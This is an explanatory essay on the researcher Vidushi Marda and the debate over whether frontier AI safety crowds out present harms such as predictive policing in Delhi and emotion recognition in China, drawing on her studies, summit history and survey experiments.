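# Vidushi Marda on AI safety, present harms and the Global South

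## Who Vidushi Marda is and what the dispute is about

Vidushi Marda is an Indian lawyer and researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's rights, above all when the police and other state bodies use it. Her work belongs to a wider critique of the debate about AI safety. The critics argue that governments and companies focus on what the most powerful models might do and neglect the harm that ordinary systems already cause. They also say that Africa, Latin America and much of Asia get too little attention in the debate, and that too few people from those regions take part. Marda appears not to have set out this whole critique in any single essay. Parts of it are in a joint statement that her organisation signed in 2023, and other parts follow from her research or come from her allies.

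### Her career

Marda studied law at Christ University in Bangalore and then worked for ARTICLE 19, an international organisation that defends freedom of expression. One early biography, Carnegie India's *Vidushi Marda*, describes her as a programme officer at ARTICLE 19 working on the legal and ethical problems of algorithmic decision-making. Another, the Social Science Research Council's *Vidushi Marda*, describes her as a senior programme officer leading ARTICLE 19's research on machine learning and human rights. She also held a nonresident post at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, where she studied how Indian law enforcement uses new technology. Neither biography is dated, though Carnegie India posted an article of hers on AI governance in July 2020.

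She then joined the steering committee of REAL ML, a nonprofit that tries to turn research on algorithmic accountability (who answers for what an automated system does) into practical changes. By October 2023 she was its co-executive director. *Vidushi Marda*, a profile published by Data & Society, a New York research institute she advises, says her work has included research on machine learning in India, China and Myanmar, advocacy on the European Union's AI Act, contributions to United Nations resolutions on privacy and free expression, and work with engineers at technical standards bodies. The Supreme Court of India cited her work in a ruling on the right to privacy.

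Marda advises a scientific assessment of AI risks, and its contributor lists are the easiest way to date her most recent move. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published in May of that year, lists her at REAL ML. Its successor of January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists her at AI Collaborative, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Martin Tisné has run AI Collaborative since November 2023, according to Geopolitique.eu's *Martin Tisné*, and founded another body, Current AI, during the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

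### Two kinds of concern

AI safety, in its broad sense, is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Since 2023, the governments that hold AI summits and the companies that build the largest models have often used the phrase more narrowly, to mean work on severe risks from the most capable models. Much of the dispute is about this narrower use. A person who works on bias in welfare software is doing AI safety in the broad sense, but may be left out of a meeting that uses the narrow one.

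Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It is the most extreme frontier risk, but frontier risk also includes harms that are not existential, such as a model helping criminals break into a hospital's network.

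Present harms are harms that deployed AI systems already cause, such as wrongful suspicion, discrimination, surveillance and denial of services. The Global South is a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia; some authors prefer "Global Majority". The name covers both governments and the people they govern, and their interests can differ sharply over police technology.

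Two imaginary cases show how different the concerns can be. In one, a company is about to release a model that might help a person with modest training build a biological weapon. In the other, a city's police use software that ranks neighbourhoods by expected crime. The software ranks one poor district too high because officers patrolled it more heavily in the past and so recorded more offences there.

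The evidence differs in the two cases. The company can't wait for an attack before judging the model, so it has to rely on tests of the model's answers, trials with volunteers, and biologists' opinions about which steps are hard. Experts can disagree about the same results. In May 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* listed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks that could emerge as capabilities advance, and noted that researchers debated their likelihood. For the police software, there are arrest data, patrol orders and records of who was stopped. An investigator with these records can check whether the ranking followed crime or only followed earlier patrols. The hard part is getting them, since the force may refuse to release them.

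The victims differ too. A biological attack could harm a great many people anywhere, and nobody can yet identify who they would be. Officers are already stopping identifiable residents of the district. Each stop does far less damage than an epidemic would, but the same people are stopped repeatedly.

In the weapon case, almost every useful remedy has to come before the harm, because a lawsuit after an epidemic would repair very little. The company can withhold the model, remove the dangerous knowledge or restrict who may use it, and a government can compel it to. A resident of the district, however, can challenge a stop in court afterwards, have a false record corrected and claim compensation, and a judge can order the police to switch the software off. This requires residents to know about the software and be able to afford a lawyer, which can't be assumed in most of the world.

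The two kinds of case overlap, since independent testing before use would help in both and a police force can build its software on a frontier model. But someone who has spent a career on the second kind will expect any discussion of AI risk to centre on evidence, law and redress.

### From "safety" to "impact"

The first international summit on AI safety in the narrow sense was held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave the topic as "the risks from the most recent advances in AI", and a minister later told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed the resulting declaration. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union recommitted to safe and inclusive AI in Seoul, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. That meeting was called the AI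 Seoul Summit, without the word "safety". In February 2025 the French government held an AI Action Summit in Paris with five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in Computer Weekly that the Paris statement "fails to build on" the safety commitments of earlier summits. India then held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*, reported that participants came from more than 100 countries. Before the summit, an Indian official described its aim as a shift "from commitments to outcomes" at an event transcribed in the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI*.

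This sequence makes the critique harder to apply than it was in 2023. Within fifteen months the narrow safety agenda no longer dominated the summits, and a year after that the summit was held in a Global South capital. Critics who wanted regulation were still unhappy. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, wrote that the turn from safety and regulation towards innovation had "reached its logical conclusion" in New Delhi. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, likewise describe the original safety vision as diluted, and see each summit as a tussle between the host country's ambitions and the AI industry. AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, credits Paris with a more varied set of participants and more timely themes in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*. Although Paris gave less attention to frontier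 risk, AIAL faults it for overlooking state-backed surveillance, the subject Marda has worked on most.

### The three claims and the record behind them

The critique comes down to three claims:

1. Debate about frontier safety sidelines present harms.
2. It misses the contexts in which people in the Global South encounter AI.
3. It leaves out the voices of people from the Global South.

The Bangalore International Centre (2023) listed Marda as a speaker at a discussion of AI policy after ChatGPT on 3 October 2023, four weeks before the Bletchley summit. The other listed speakers were Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal; Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre in New York; and Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla. The announcement refers to "existential risk (x-risk) doomers trying to shape the narrative on regulation", but the organisers wrote that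 phrase. The centre's published recording, *Navigating the Post-AI Hype Era*, names only Whittaker, Kak and Tiwari as speakers, so neither the phrase nor the arguments on the recording can be attributed to Marda.

A later recording, the Bangalore International Centre's *Echoes of AI*, does name her. In it she talks with the journalist Madhumita Murgia about *Code Dependent*, Murgia's book on people whose lives automated systems have changed, including children whom a system marked as future criminals. The subject fits her interests, but the organisers' description of the book is not evidence of what she thinks about frontier safety.

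The best evidence is a text that REAL ML signed while she was its co-executive director. The British government had invited REAL ML to Bletchley along with other civil society groups. On the summit's first day, REAL ML and eleven other signatories issued the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by one of the twelve, the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). REAL ML signed as an organisation, and Marda was not among the five people who signed in their own names. It is reasonable to suppose that she agreed with the text, but its sentences can't be quoted as hers.

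The signatories acknowledged that possible harms from frontier models may have motivated the summit, but said that "existing AI systems are already having significant harmful impacts". They cited software that sets workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration, security and schools. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws and then add new ones, with independent testing, legal liability and redress for people harmed by AI systems.

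The signatories argued that society will be unready for tomorrow's problems unless it builds the laws, institutions and powers that today's problems already require. On this view, work on present harms lays the groundwork for handling later risks. The signatories did not dismiss those later risks, and they asked for regulation of "the full range of risks". One of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so it is very unlikely to have signed a statement dismissing them.

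Others have stated this position more sharply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) introduced the same text as a call to regulate established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models", a contrast that the signatories had not drawn so starkly. Two days before the summit, the open letter announced in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) took an even harder line. ARTICLE 19 signed that letter, but Marda had by then left it for REAL ML, so its signature is not reliable evidence of her views. This record fairly links her to the view that governments should give priority to present harms, but not to the stronger view that frontier risk is merely a distraction from them.

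The claim about Global South contexts rests mostly on inference. In the CDT communiqué, the signatories objected to treating AI safety as a purely scientific matter for the laboratory. They wanted researchers to examine AI systems "in the contexts in which they are used", within institutions and power structures, and to ask whether AI is the right tool for a task. They did not apply the point to any country. In Marda's case, the connection to the Global South comes from her own work, chiefly her studies of predictive policing in Delhi and of emotion recognition in China. In *India and Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Marda (2020) also starts from systems in daily use, describing AI as "increasingly embedded in society" and giving social media feeds and law enforcement as examples. That article appeared three years before Bletchley, so it cannot be a reply to the frontier debate.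 Someone with this record would probably find laboratory tests of a model a poor guide to what an Indian police station will do with it, but this is a guess about her opinion.

The claim about voices has firmer support. The signatories asked governments to bring more people into AI policy, "particularly from regions outside of the Global North", and warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further. They saw themselves as part of the problem and described their own views as those of "a limited few", with reason, since the Ada Lovelace Institute described the signatories as based in the UK and the USA.

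The guest list partly supports the complaint. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the governments of Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda among the confirmed attendees. Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the same list, only the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina come from Africa or Latin America, and none has its headquarters in India. Independent researchers and advocates from the Global South therefore had very few seats. This is a serious gap for anyone who studies state surveillance, because a government that buys surveillance cameras is poorly placed to speak for the people being watched.

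Marda is a partial exception to the exclusion the critics describe. She is an Indian researcher whose organisation was at Bletchley, and she has advised the safety report since its first edition. Her advisory role does not establish what she thinks of the frontier agenda either, because the 2024 and 2025 reports both carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of any individual in their writing or advisory groups.

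## What her research found about policing and surveillance

Most of Marda's evidence about present harms comes from two studies. In a 2020 paper, she and the sociologist Shivangi Narayan examined how the Delhi police map crime. In a 2021 report for ARTICLE 19, she and Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the Chinese market for emotion recognition software. This software is marketed as able to infer a person's feelings or intentions from the face, voice or body. In both cases Marda concluded that authorities should abandon the technology rather than try to improve it. The evidence from China supports that conclusion better than the evidence from Delhi does.

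### How the Delhi police make a crime map

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, and directs police accordingly. In December 2015 the Delhi police agreed to develop such a system with a research institute of the Indian Space Research Organisation, according to *CAG report card finds Delhi Police lacking*, a summary of a report by India's national auditor. The Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS) is a web application that officers can open at any police station in the city. It draws on emergency calls, a national police database and older crime records, according to *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, an overview by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in. It is meant to map crime hotspots live, find patterns in criminal behaviour and analyse suspects.

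Marda and Narayan's paper, *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, is mostly about what happens before any software makes a forecast. Marda explained in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19* that they had hoped to obtain datasets, models and results. After spending time with the police, they decided to start earlier, with how staff create the data and what they take for granted. They studied the Digital Mapping Division, where staff mapped hotspots by hand, work that CMAPS was to build on. The study is therefore evidence about the data going into the system and does not measure the accuracy of its forecasts.

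The data usually begin with a phone call. A call taker writes down the details and chooses a category of crime. If the case goes further, a police station registers a first information report, the formal complaint that opens an investigation. Staff plot the calls and reports on a map of the city so officers can see where crime concentrates and send patrols there.

People make judgements at each of these steps. Narayan described some of them in *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, a Polis Project essay that draws on conversations with Delhi officers in 2017. Call takers told her that people in "posh areas" do not ring the emergency number and that people in poor areas are always fighting with each other. Marda reported that staff took calls from poorer people less seriously than those from affluent areas. In calls about crimes against women, they might ask whether the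 victim had been out with a male friend or what she was wearing. A call taker with these views can easily miscategorise a call.

The call takers also work with a poor location database, and residents of temporary settlements often have addresses that don't follow a standard form. Mapping staff then decide which offences to plot and which, as Marda put it, "can be forgotten or negotiated away". The finished map uses the same colours and symbols for rich and poor districts, and shows dots without explaining them.

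Officers' beliefs also affect how they read the map. One policeman told Narayan that "Muslim areas" were responsible for crime in Delhi. When she pointed out that his own maps showed no crime there, he answered that the residents went to richer districts to steal. Narayan found that officers treated an absence of crime in these areas as an aberration, but took even a small rise as proof of what they already believed.

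The 2020 paper sorts the problems into historical, representational and measurement bias. In the usual sense of these terms, historical bias is unfairness already in the world that the data describe, such as decades of closer policing of some communities. Representational bias means that the data contain too many or too few records of some groups. Measurement bias means that the data record a poor substitute for what is being studied, such as phone calls instead of crimes.

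These biases can distort the map in opposite directions. It exaggerates crime in poor districts if poor residents phone the police more often than rich ones, but understates it if call takers dismiss poor callers, and victims there then get less protection. Narayan argues that on balance the statistics include more poor residents than rich ones. That is plausible given what officers told her, but conversations and observation can't show how large the effect is.

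### An invented example

Suppose a fictional city has two districts, Eastside and Westside, each with 100 street offences a month. Eastside is poor, and its residents report 60 of the offences to the police. Westside is rich, and its residents report only 40, because many of them rely on private guards. The police map shows 60 dots in Eastside and 40 in Westside. An officer who reads it as a map of crime will conclude that Eastside has 50% more crime than Westside, although both have the same amount.

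The police have ten spare patrols, and they send eight to Eastside and two to Westside. Each patrol comes across three offences a month that nobody phoned in. Eastside now has 84 recorded offences (60 + 24) and Westside has 46 (40 + 6). Eastside's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 65%, though crime itself hasn't changed. If the police then move one more patrol from Westside to Eastside, the next month's figures are 87 and 43, and Eastside's share reaches 67%.

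Unequal reporting made the map wrong before the patrols moved. The patrols made it worse because the offences they discovered went into the same data. If the police mapped only phone calls, Eastside's share would stop climbing, but the map would still show 60 offences against 40. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes both problems in real systems. Feedback is worse for offences that police discover themselves, such as during a stop and search, and hotspot maps are sensitive to differences in how readily people report crime.

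How much harm the feedback does, and to whom, depends on the city and the software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modelled Baltimore and found that feedback concentrated police in certain neighbourhoods. Predictive policing was still fairer and more accurate than simpler hotspot policing, though its bias grew faster in most scenarios. The results also went against the common assumption that these systems are biased specifically against Black neighbourhoods. The Baltimore figures can't be assumed to apply to Delhi, where the records and social divisions are different, but they show that the alternative to a predictive system may be biased too.

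### Could better data repair the map?

A defender of predictive policing could accept everything in the Delhi study and ask for better data. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a field trial in Pittsburgh that took this approach. The researchers used only emergency calls and reports of selected crimes, leaving out arrests, drug offences and any information about race or income. They also sent patrols to temporary hotspots, which spread police presence more widely than patrols of chronic hotspots did. No temporary hotspot received patrols more than 15% of the time over the year. The researchers said their data were probably less biased than arrest records, but not necessarily unbiased.

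Delhi now has a similar project. *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction* (Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary, 2026) uses Delhi police records of emergency calls about snatching and robbery from October 2019 to March 2021. Choudhary is a retired police officer. Police sources told the researchers that fewer than 15% of such calls become formal complaints, so the calls give a much fuller picture of street crime than formal complaints do. Their model spreads each past incident over the nearby streets and hours, weights each past week, and adds the results into a map for the coming week. About 80% of the street crimes occurred in the 20% of locations that the model ranked highest.

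The model also corrected some police assumptions. On one evening map, it left 20 of Delhi's 191 metro stations out of its hotspots, although officers tend to regard the stations as prone to street crime.

However, the researchers got the 80% figure by testing the forecasts against later calls, so a crime that nobody phoned in was missing from both the forecast data and the test. The model could therefore score well and still miss much of the crime in a district whose residents don't call the police. The researchers also discarded 5,295 of 51,230 records because they could not establish a reliable location. Given what Narayan found about addresses, the discarded records may have come disproportionately from temporary settlements, though someone would have to check this. Sriram and colleagues leave under-reporting and the effect of patrols on crime to future research.

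This illustrates the case for ethnographic methods that Marda and Narayan made in a separate 2021 paper. An ethnographer spends time with people at work, watches what they do and asks them why. An auditor with only the software and its data would see a table of incidents with times and coordinates. The table would look complete because it would contain no trace of callers the police had sent away, but an ethnographer sitting in the call room could notice them. The civil society communiqué of 2023 included a call for research of this kind.

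Ethnography is slow and needs police cooperation, and a few striking conversations may not be typical of a large force. A survey that asked Delhi residents about crimes they had suffered, reported or not, would measure the gap in the data much better. The two methods work well together, since the survey team can use the fieldwork to decide which gaps to look for.

Marda doesn't think this kind of repair is worth attempting. When Analytics India Magazine asked whether governments should ban predictive policing, she answered that the police should "abandon the idea" and adopt more thoughtful practices. She reasoned that every forecast assumes the future will resemble the past, and that India's criminal justice records come from an unfair past. Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* gives her some support, noting that training the software on victims' reports instead of arrests does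 not appear to make it less biased.

The Delhi study mostly shows a faulty system that better data might fix, rather than one that nobody should use even if its answers were right. In the conversation about "Muslim areas", the map was closer to the evidence than the policeman was. If the police stopped using the map, the same officers would still decide where to patrol, with the same beliefs about Muslims and the poor.

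To justify giving up the map altogether, Marda must also claim that officers will use it to confirm their prejudices, and that a prejudice is harder to challenge once it looks like data. Narayan's fieldwork supports this with examples, but comparing districts that used the map with districts that did not would provide much stronger evidence.

### Emotion recognition in China

The case against emotion recognition depends much less on biased records. For ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), Marda and Ahmed searched two Chinese academic databases and a directory of Chinese technology companies. From the 19 emotion recognition firms in the directory, they selected eight whose products fitted the uses they wanted to study. They found 19 more firms through academic papers and news stories, for a total of 27. They then looked for Mandarin news coverage and for named institutions that had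 tried the products.

They covered public security, driving and education. In public security, companies sold the software for picking out suspicious people in a crowd, watching someone more closely after a first alert, and interrogation. One interrogation product displayed a "tension index" and could recommend further inspection. Another company said its prison system would alert staff when inmates showed "abnormal emotions". In driving, the companies monitored drivers, and insurers were among those interested. In education, software tracked whether pupils were paying attention. The young people whose views the researchers found mostly reported distrust, anxiety or indifference.

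The reported successes were often insubstantial. Local news said authorities at Yiwu railway station had used one firm's system to catch 153 "criminals" in a year, but the headline was about people carrying two identity cards. Chinese police academics also cited an American airport programme that trained officers to spot suspicious expressions. They left out the evidence that the programme had no scientific basis and led to racial profiling.

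Most of these products rest on a theory, developed by the psychologist Paul Ekman in the 1960s, that people everywhere show the same emotions with the same facial expressions. For the products to work, the theory must be true, and software must also be able to infer a feeling from a face reliably enough for someone to act on the result. According to a review of about 1,000 papers that Marda and Ahmed cite, attempts to read feelings from facial movements alone are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity". Other researchers combined the results of many experiments and found only weak links between six basic emotions and the expressions supposed to reveal them. A person may scowl because they are angry, because they are concentrating or because the sun is in their eyes.

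Police uses also assume that people feel guilty before they commit a crime and that their faces show it. For example, an academic at a Chinese police academy proposed training software on videos of criminals from before and after their crimes, so that it could recognise the same movements in people with no criminal record. Such software could flag an innocent traveller who is only nervous.

Marda and Ahmed called for a ban on the design, development, sale and use of emotion recognition technology, because they judged it incompatible with human rights as well as scientifically unsound. They considered and rejected asking for more accurate software instead, since that would not have met their human rights objection. Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity* quotes Marda as saying that the technology has no ethical uses and conflicts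 with privacy, dignity, freedom of opinion and the right against self-incrimination.

Together, the two objections make a strong argument for banning the software in police interrogation, because better accuracy would only change who is harmed. If the software is inaccurate, police will suspect people for feelings they never had. If it becomes accurate, police will be able to learn what a suspect feels without the suspect agreeing to say anything, and some companies have already hinted that their products could get around the protection against self-incrimination.

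The report's case against emotion recognition is weaker for some uses. A driver who installs a drowsiness alarm in their own car has agreed to it, and closing eyelids are much better evidence of sleepiness than a frown is of guilt. Marda and Ahmed also relied on documents, including company marketing, and some of the 27 firms they studied may already have closed. For several station and airport trials, they could not tell whether the cameras had read emotions or only recognised faces. The report is therefore good evidence of what companies were selling and what officials wanted to buy, but weaker evidence of how many people the software had affected.

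Marda expected emotion recognition to spread. She said in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2021) that adding it is cheap once a city has cameras, and that this was "not just a China problem." The researchers had found no company with immediate plans to export its product, although firms with large foreign markets, such as Huawei and Hikvision, were working on the technology.

### What has changed since

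European lawmakers have adopted part of what ARTICLE 19 wanted. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act still allows police to use emotion recognition under conditions, classifying it as high-risk. The ban would cover the classroom products that Marda and Ahmed described, but not the interrogation products, where their argument is strongest.

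The Act treats predictive policing in a similar way. It prohibits software that uses only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. A hotspot map makes predictions about places, so the prohibition would not cover a European version of the Delhi map.

Indian police have meanwhile acquired many more AI systems. SFLC.in's overview, which uses sources up to November 2025, describes cameras that raise an alert when someone loiters or a crowd grows, number plate readers that log where vehicles go, and drones that track people and cars. Deccan Herald reports in *Map software, AI to lend a hand in Bengaluru crime fight* that the city's police map hotspots from formal complaints and helpline calls, and that one division has compared its map with its camera locations to find "surveillance gaps". If the police put cameras in those gaps, they will detect more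 offences in places that already rank high, much as the extra patrols did in Eastside.

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* found that the distribution of cameras and police stations in the city is likely to expose some sections of society to more surveillance than others. The Delhi High Court authorised face recognition in 2018 for tracing missing children, but news reports later confirmed that the police had used it on crowds at political rallies and protests.

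Some police surveillance equipment works poorly. The police's AI control centre in Odisha failed to detect a stampede that killed three people during a religious festival, and investigators found that only 123 of its 275 cameras were working. Most alerts from cameras installed to protect women were false alarms, according to research that SFLC.in cites, and the alerts overwhelmed understaffed control rooms. But the same cameras allowed police to watch protesters, sex workers and political activists. Better software might reduce the false alarms, but it would also make this surveillance more effective.

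These systems also remain hard to study from outside. Authorities have often refused requests for details of predictive policing under India's Right to Information Act, citing commercial confidence or blanket exemptions. India's 2023 data protection law lets the government exempt its own agencies on broad grounds such as public order, and it gives people no right to human review of automated decisions.

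## Whether frontier safety crowds out present harms

The Delhi police began planning their crime-mapping system in 2015, and the Delhi High Court authorised face recognition in 2018. Frontier safety had little political weight in either year, so it can't have caused these harms. The distraction claim is that focusing on frontier or existential risk now diverts the attention, money or political will that governments need to correct these harms.

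### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the argument is that frontier risk is not real, or is so remote that effort spent on it is wasted. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* came close to this. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that criticises it, the editorial called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering. The weak version is that the risk may be real but governments have their priorities wrong. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on harms in the Global South, makes this argument. It accepts that existential risks "should not be downplayed entirely" but objects to ranking them above everything else.

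Marda's record supports only the weak version, since the Bletchley communiqué that REAL ML signed asked governments to regulate both current and future risks. More than 100 organisations sent a harsher open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, which called the summit "a closed-door event" and complained of "discredited predictive policing", a subject close to Marda's research. She is not among the signatories named in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. The replies discussed below respond to a position she shares with others, and none names her.

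Spelled out, the weak version has four premises:

1. Governments, funders and the public have limited attention, money and time for AI.
2. Since 2023, frontier risk has taken a large share of them.
3. People harmed by existing systems have lost protection as a result.
4. This ordering is unjustified, because present harms are documented and fall on people with little power.

Hardly anyone disputes that resources are limited. The argument is over the other three premises.

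### Where the attention and money went

There is good evidence that the debate changed in 2023. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the Bletchley summit, describes a sharp turn towards existential or catastrophic risk after the release of ChatGPT. It attributes this partly to American technology companies, whose executives were becoming more involved in policy discussions. The commentary supports their involvement, since rules are unlikely to work without it, but argues that it hinders serious discussion of misinformation and threats to elections. Human rights advocates had been investigating face recognition and risk scores in criminal justice since the mid-2010s. Several of them make the same complaint in Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, calling AI safety "a distraction" from the unequal effects of AI.

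Present harms remained part of the discussion, however. On the first day of the Bletchley summit Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that Harris's speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI". Chen is policy director of Data & Society, the institute that Marda advises. The objection is to how politicians framed present harms, which is a milder criticism than saying they ignored them.

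The evidence about money is weaker. Sunak said his government had invested £100 million in a taskforce on AI safety, more than any other country. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, argue that concern about the far future receives "outsized resources". They say the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure taken from a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong. They give no matching total for work on present harms, so the figure can't show how lopsided the funding is.

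It is also unclear where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who gives because they fear extinction might never have paid for a lawsuit over welfare software. The £100 million is a better example of a trade-off, since it was public money that the British government could have spent on regulators.

Müller and Spielkamp also point to political access. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. People worried about extinction therefore had a route to an important office, but this doesn't show that Heinrich gave up any measure on present harms because of them.

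Attention to frontier risk has shrunk since 2023 in some of the places that matter. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit, and approves of the change. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force counted only four of its thirty members who focused on safety, and said the rest had come "to talk growth". That is one member's view of one committee, but it suggests that frontier safety and present harms now both compete with growth, which gets more attention than either.

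### The survey experiments

Much of the reply to the distraction claim rests on Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about current problems. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

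Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines with short introductory texts, about existential risks in one group, immediate risks in another and AI's benefits in the third. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each effect. In the second, they rated how likely each effect was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

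The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised, rather than lowered, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The rise in the third experiment was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

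The second experiment found some evidence of distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, their rating was instead 0.11 points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. The figures reported there imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall in concern is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

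This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make readers indifferent to bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a finance ministry that pays for one programme has less to spend on others. The researchers also supplied the headlines themselves, so they could not see whether an editor who runs a doomsday story drops one about welfare software.

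Hoes put the finding more carefully than the article's title does. The University of Zurich quotes her as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the study as evidence about individuals and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

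Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They say public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, a claim they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, anyone campaigning for rules on frontier models has a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

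### Whether anyone lost protection

The distraction claim holds only if governments have protected people less than they would have without the frontier debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, separates the causal steps in the claim and questions them. Some critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from current harms. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development led to worry about extinction. The paper agrees more with critics who blame the prominence of technology executives. Executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from current harms, though they could do so without mentioning extinction.

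The closest thing to direct evidence is a speech Sunak gave a week before Bletchley. He said the UK would not rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". That is a fair question about a new frontier model, but a poor reason to delay rules for software that decides who receives benefits, because researchers have studied such software for years. Six days later, the signatories of the CDT communiqué rejected this kind of reasoning, arguing that open research questions did not excuse delay on problems governments already knew how to tackle.

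Sunak explained his reluctance to regulate by saying that his government believed in innovation and would always have "a presumption to encourage it". He might therefore have declined to regulate welfare software even if nobody had ever raised existential risk.

The advocates in Just Security support the claim, but their explanation raises a similar difficulty for it. They complain that recent AI laws and agreements either lack force or exempt the most harmful uses, and they attribute the exemptions partly to national security concerns and a belief that widespread AI is inevitable. That explanation fits Indian policing better than distraction by frontier safety does. The exemptions in India's data protection law rest on grounds such as public order, which have nothing to do with frontier models. European lawmakers also completed the AI Act, which partially bans predictive policing and emotion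 recognition, when concern about frontier risk was near the height of its influence.

If attention to frontier risk had been holding back action on present harms, the Paris summit should have produced more action on those harms, because governments had by then lost interest in frontier risk. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article on the summit's statement, found that the statement did not "meaningfully tackle" present harms either. On energy and work, it only set up observatories to study the effects. A single summit is weak evidence, because these meetings rarely produce binding rules on anything, but it suggests that reducing attention to frontier risk is not enough to help the people Marda writes about.

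A turn to "immediate" risks also doesn't guarantee that governments will scrutinise the police. A committee of the UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* lists the near-term security risks the committee had in mind as cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. A minister's response to all of these risks could include buying more surveillance cameras.

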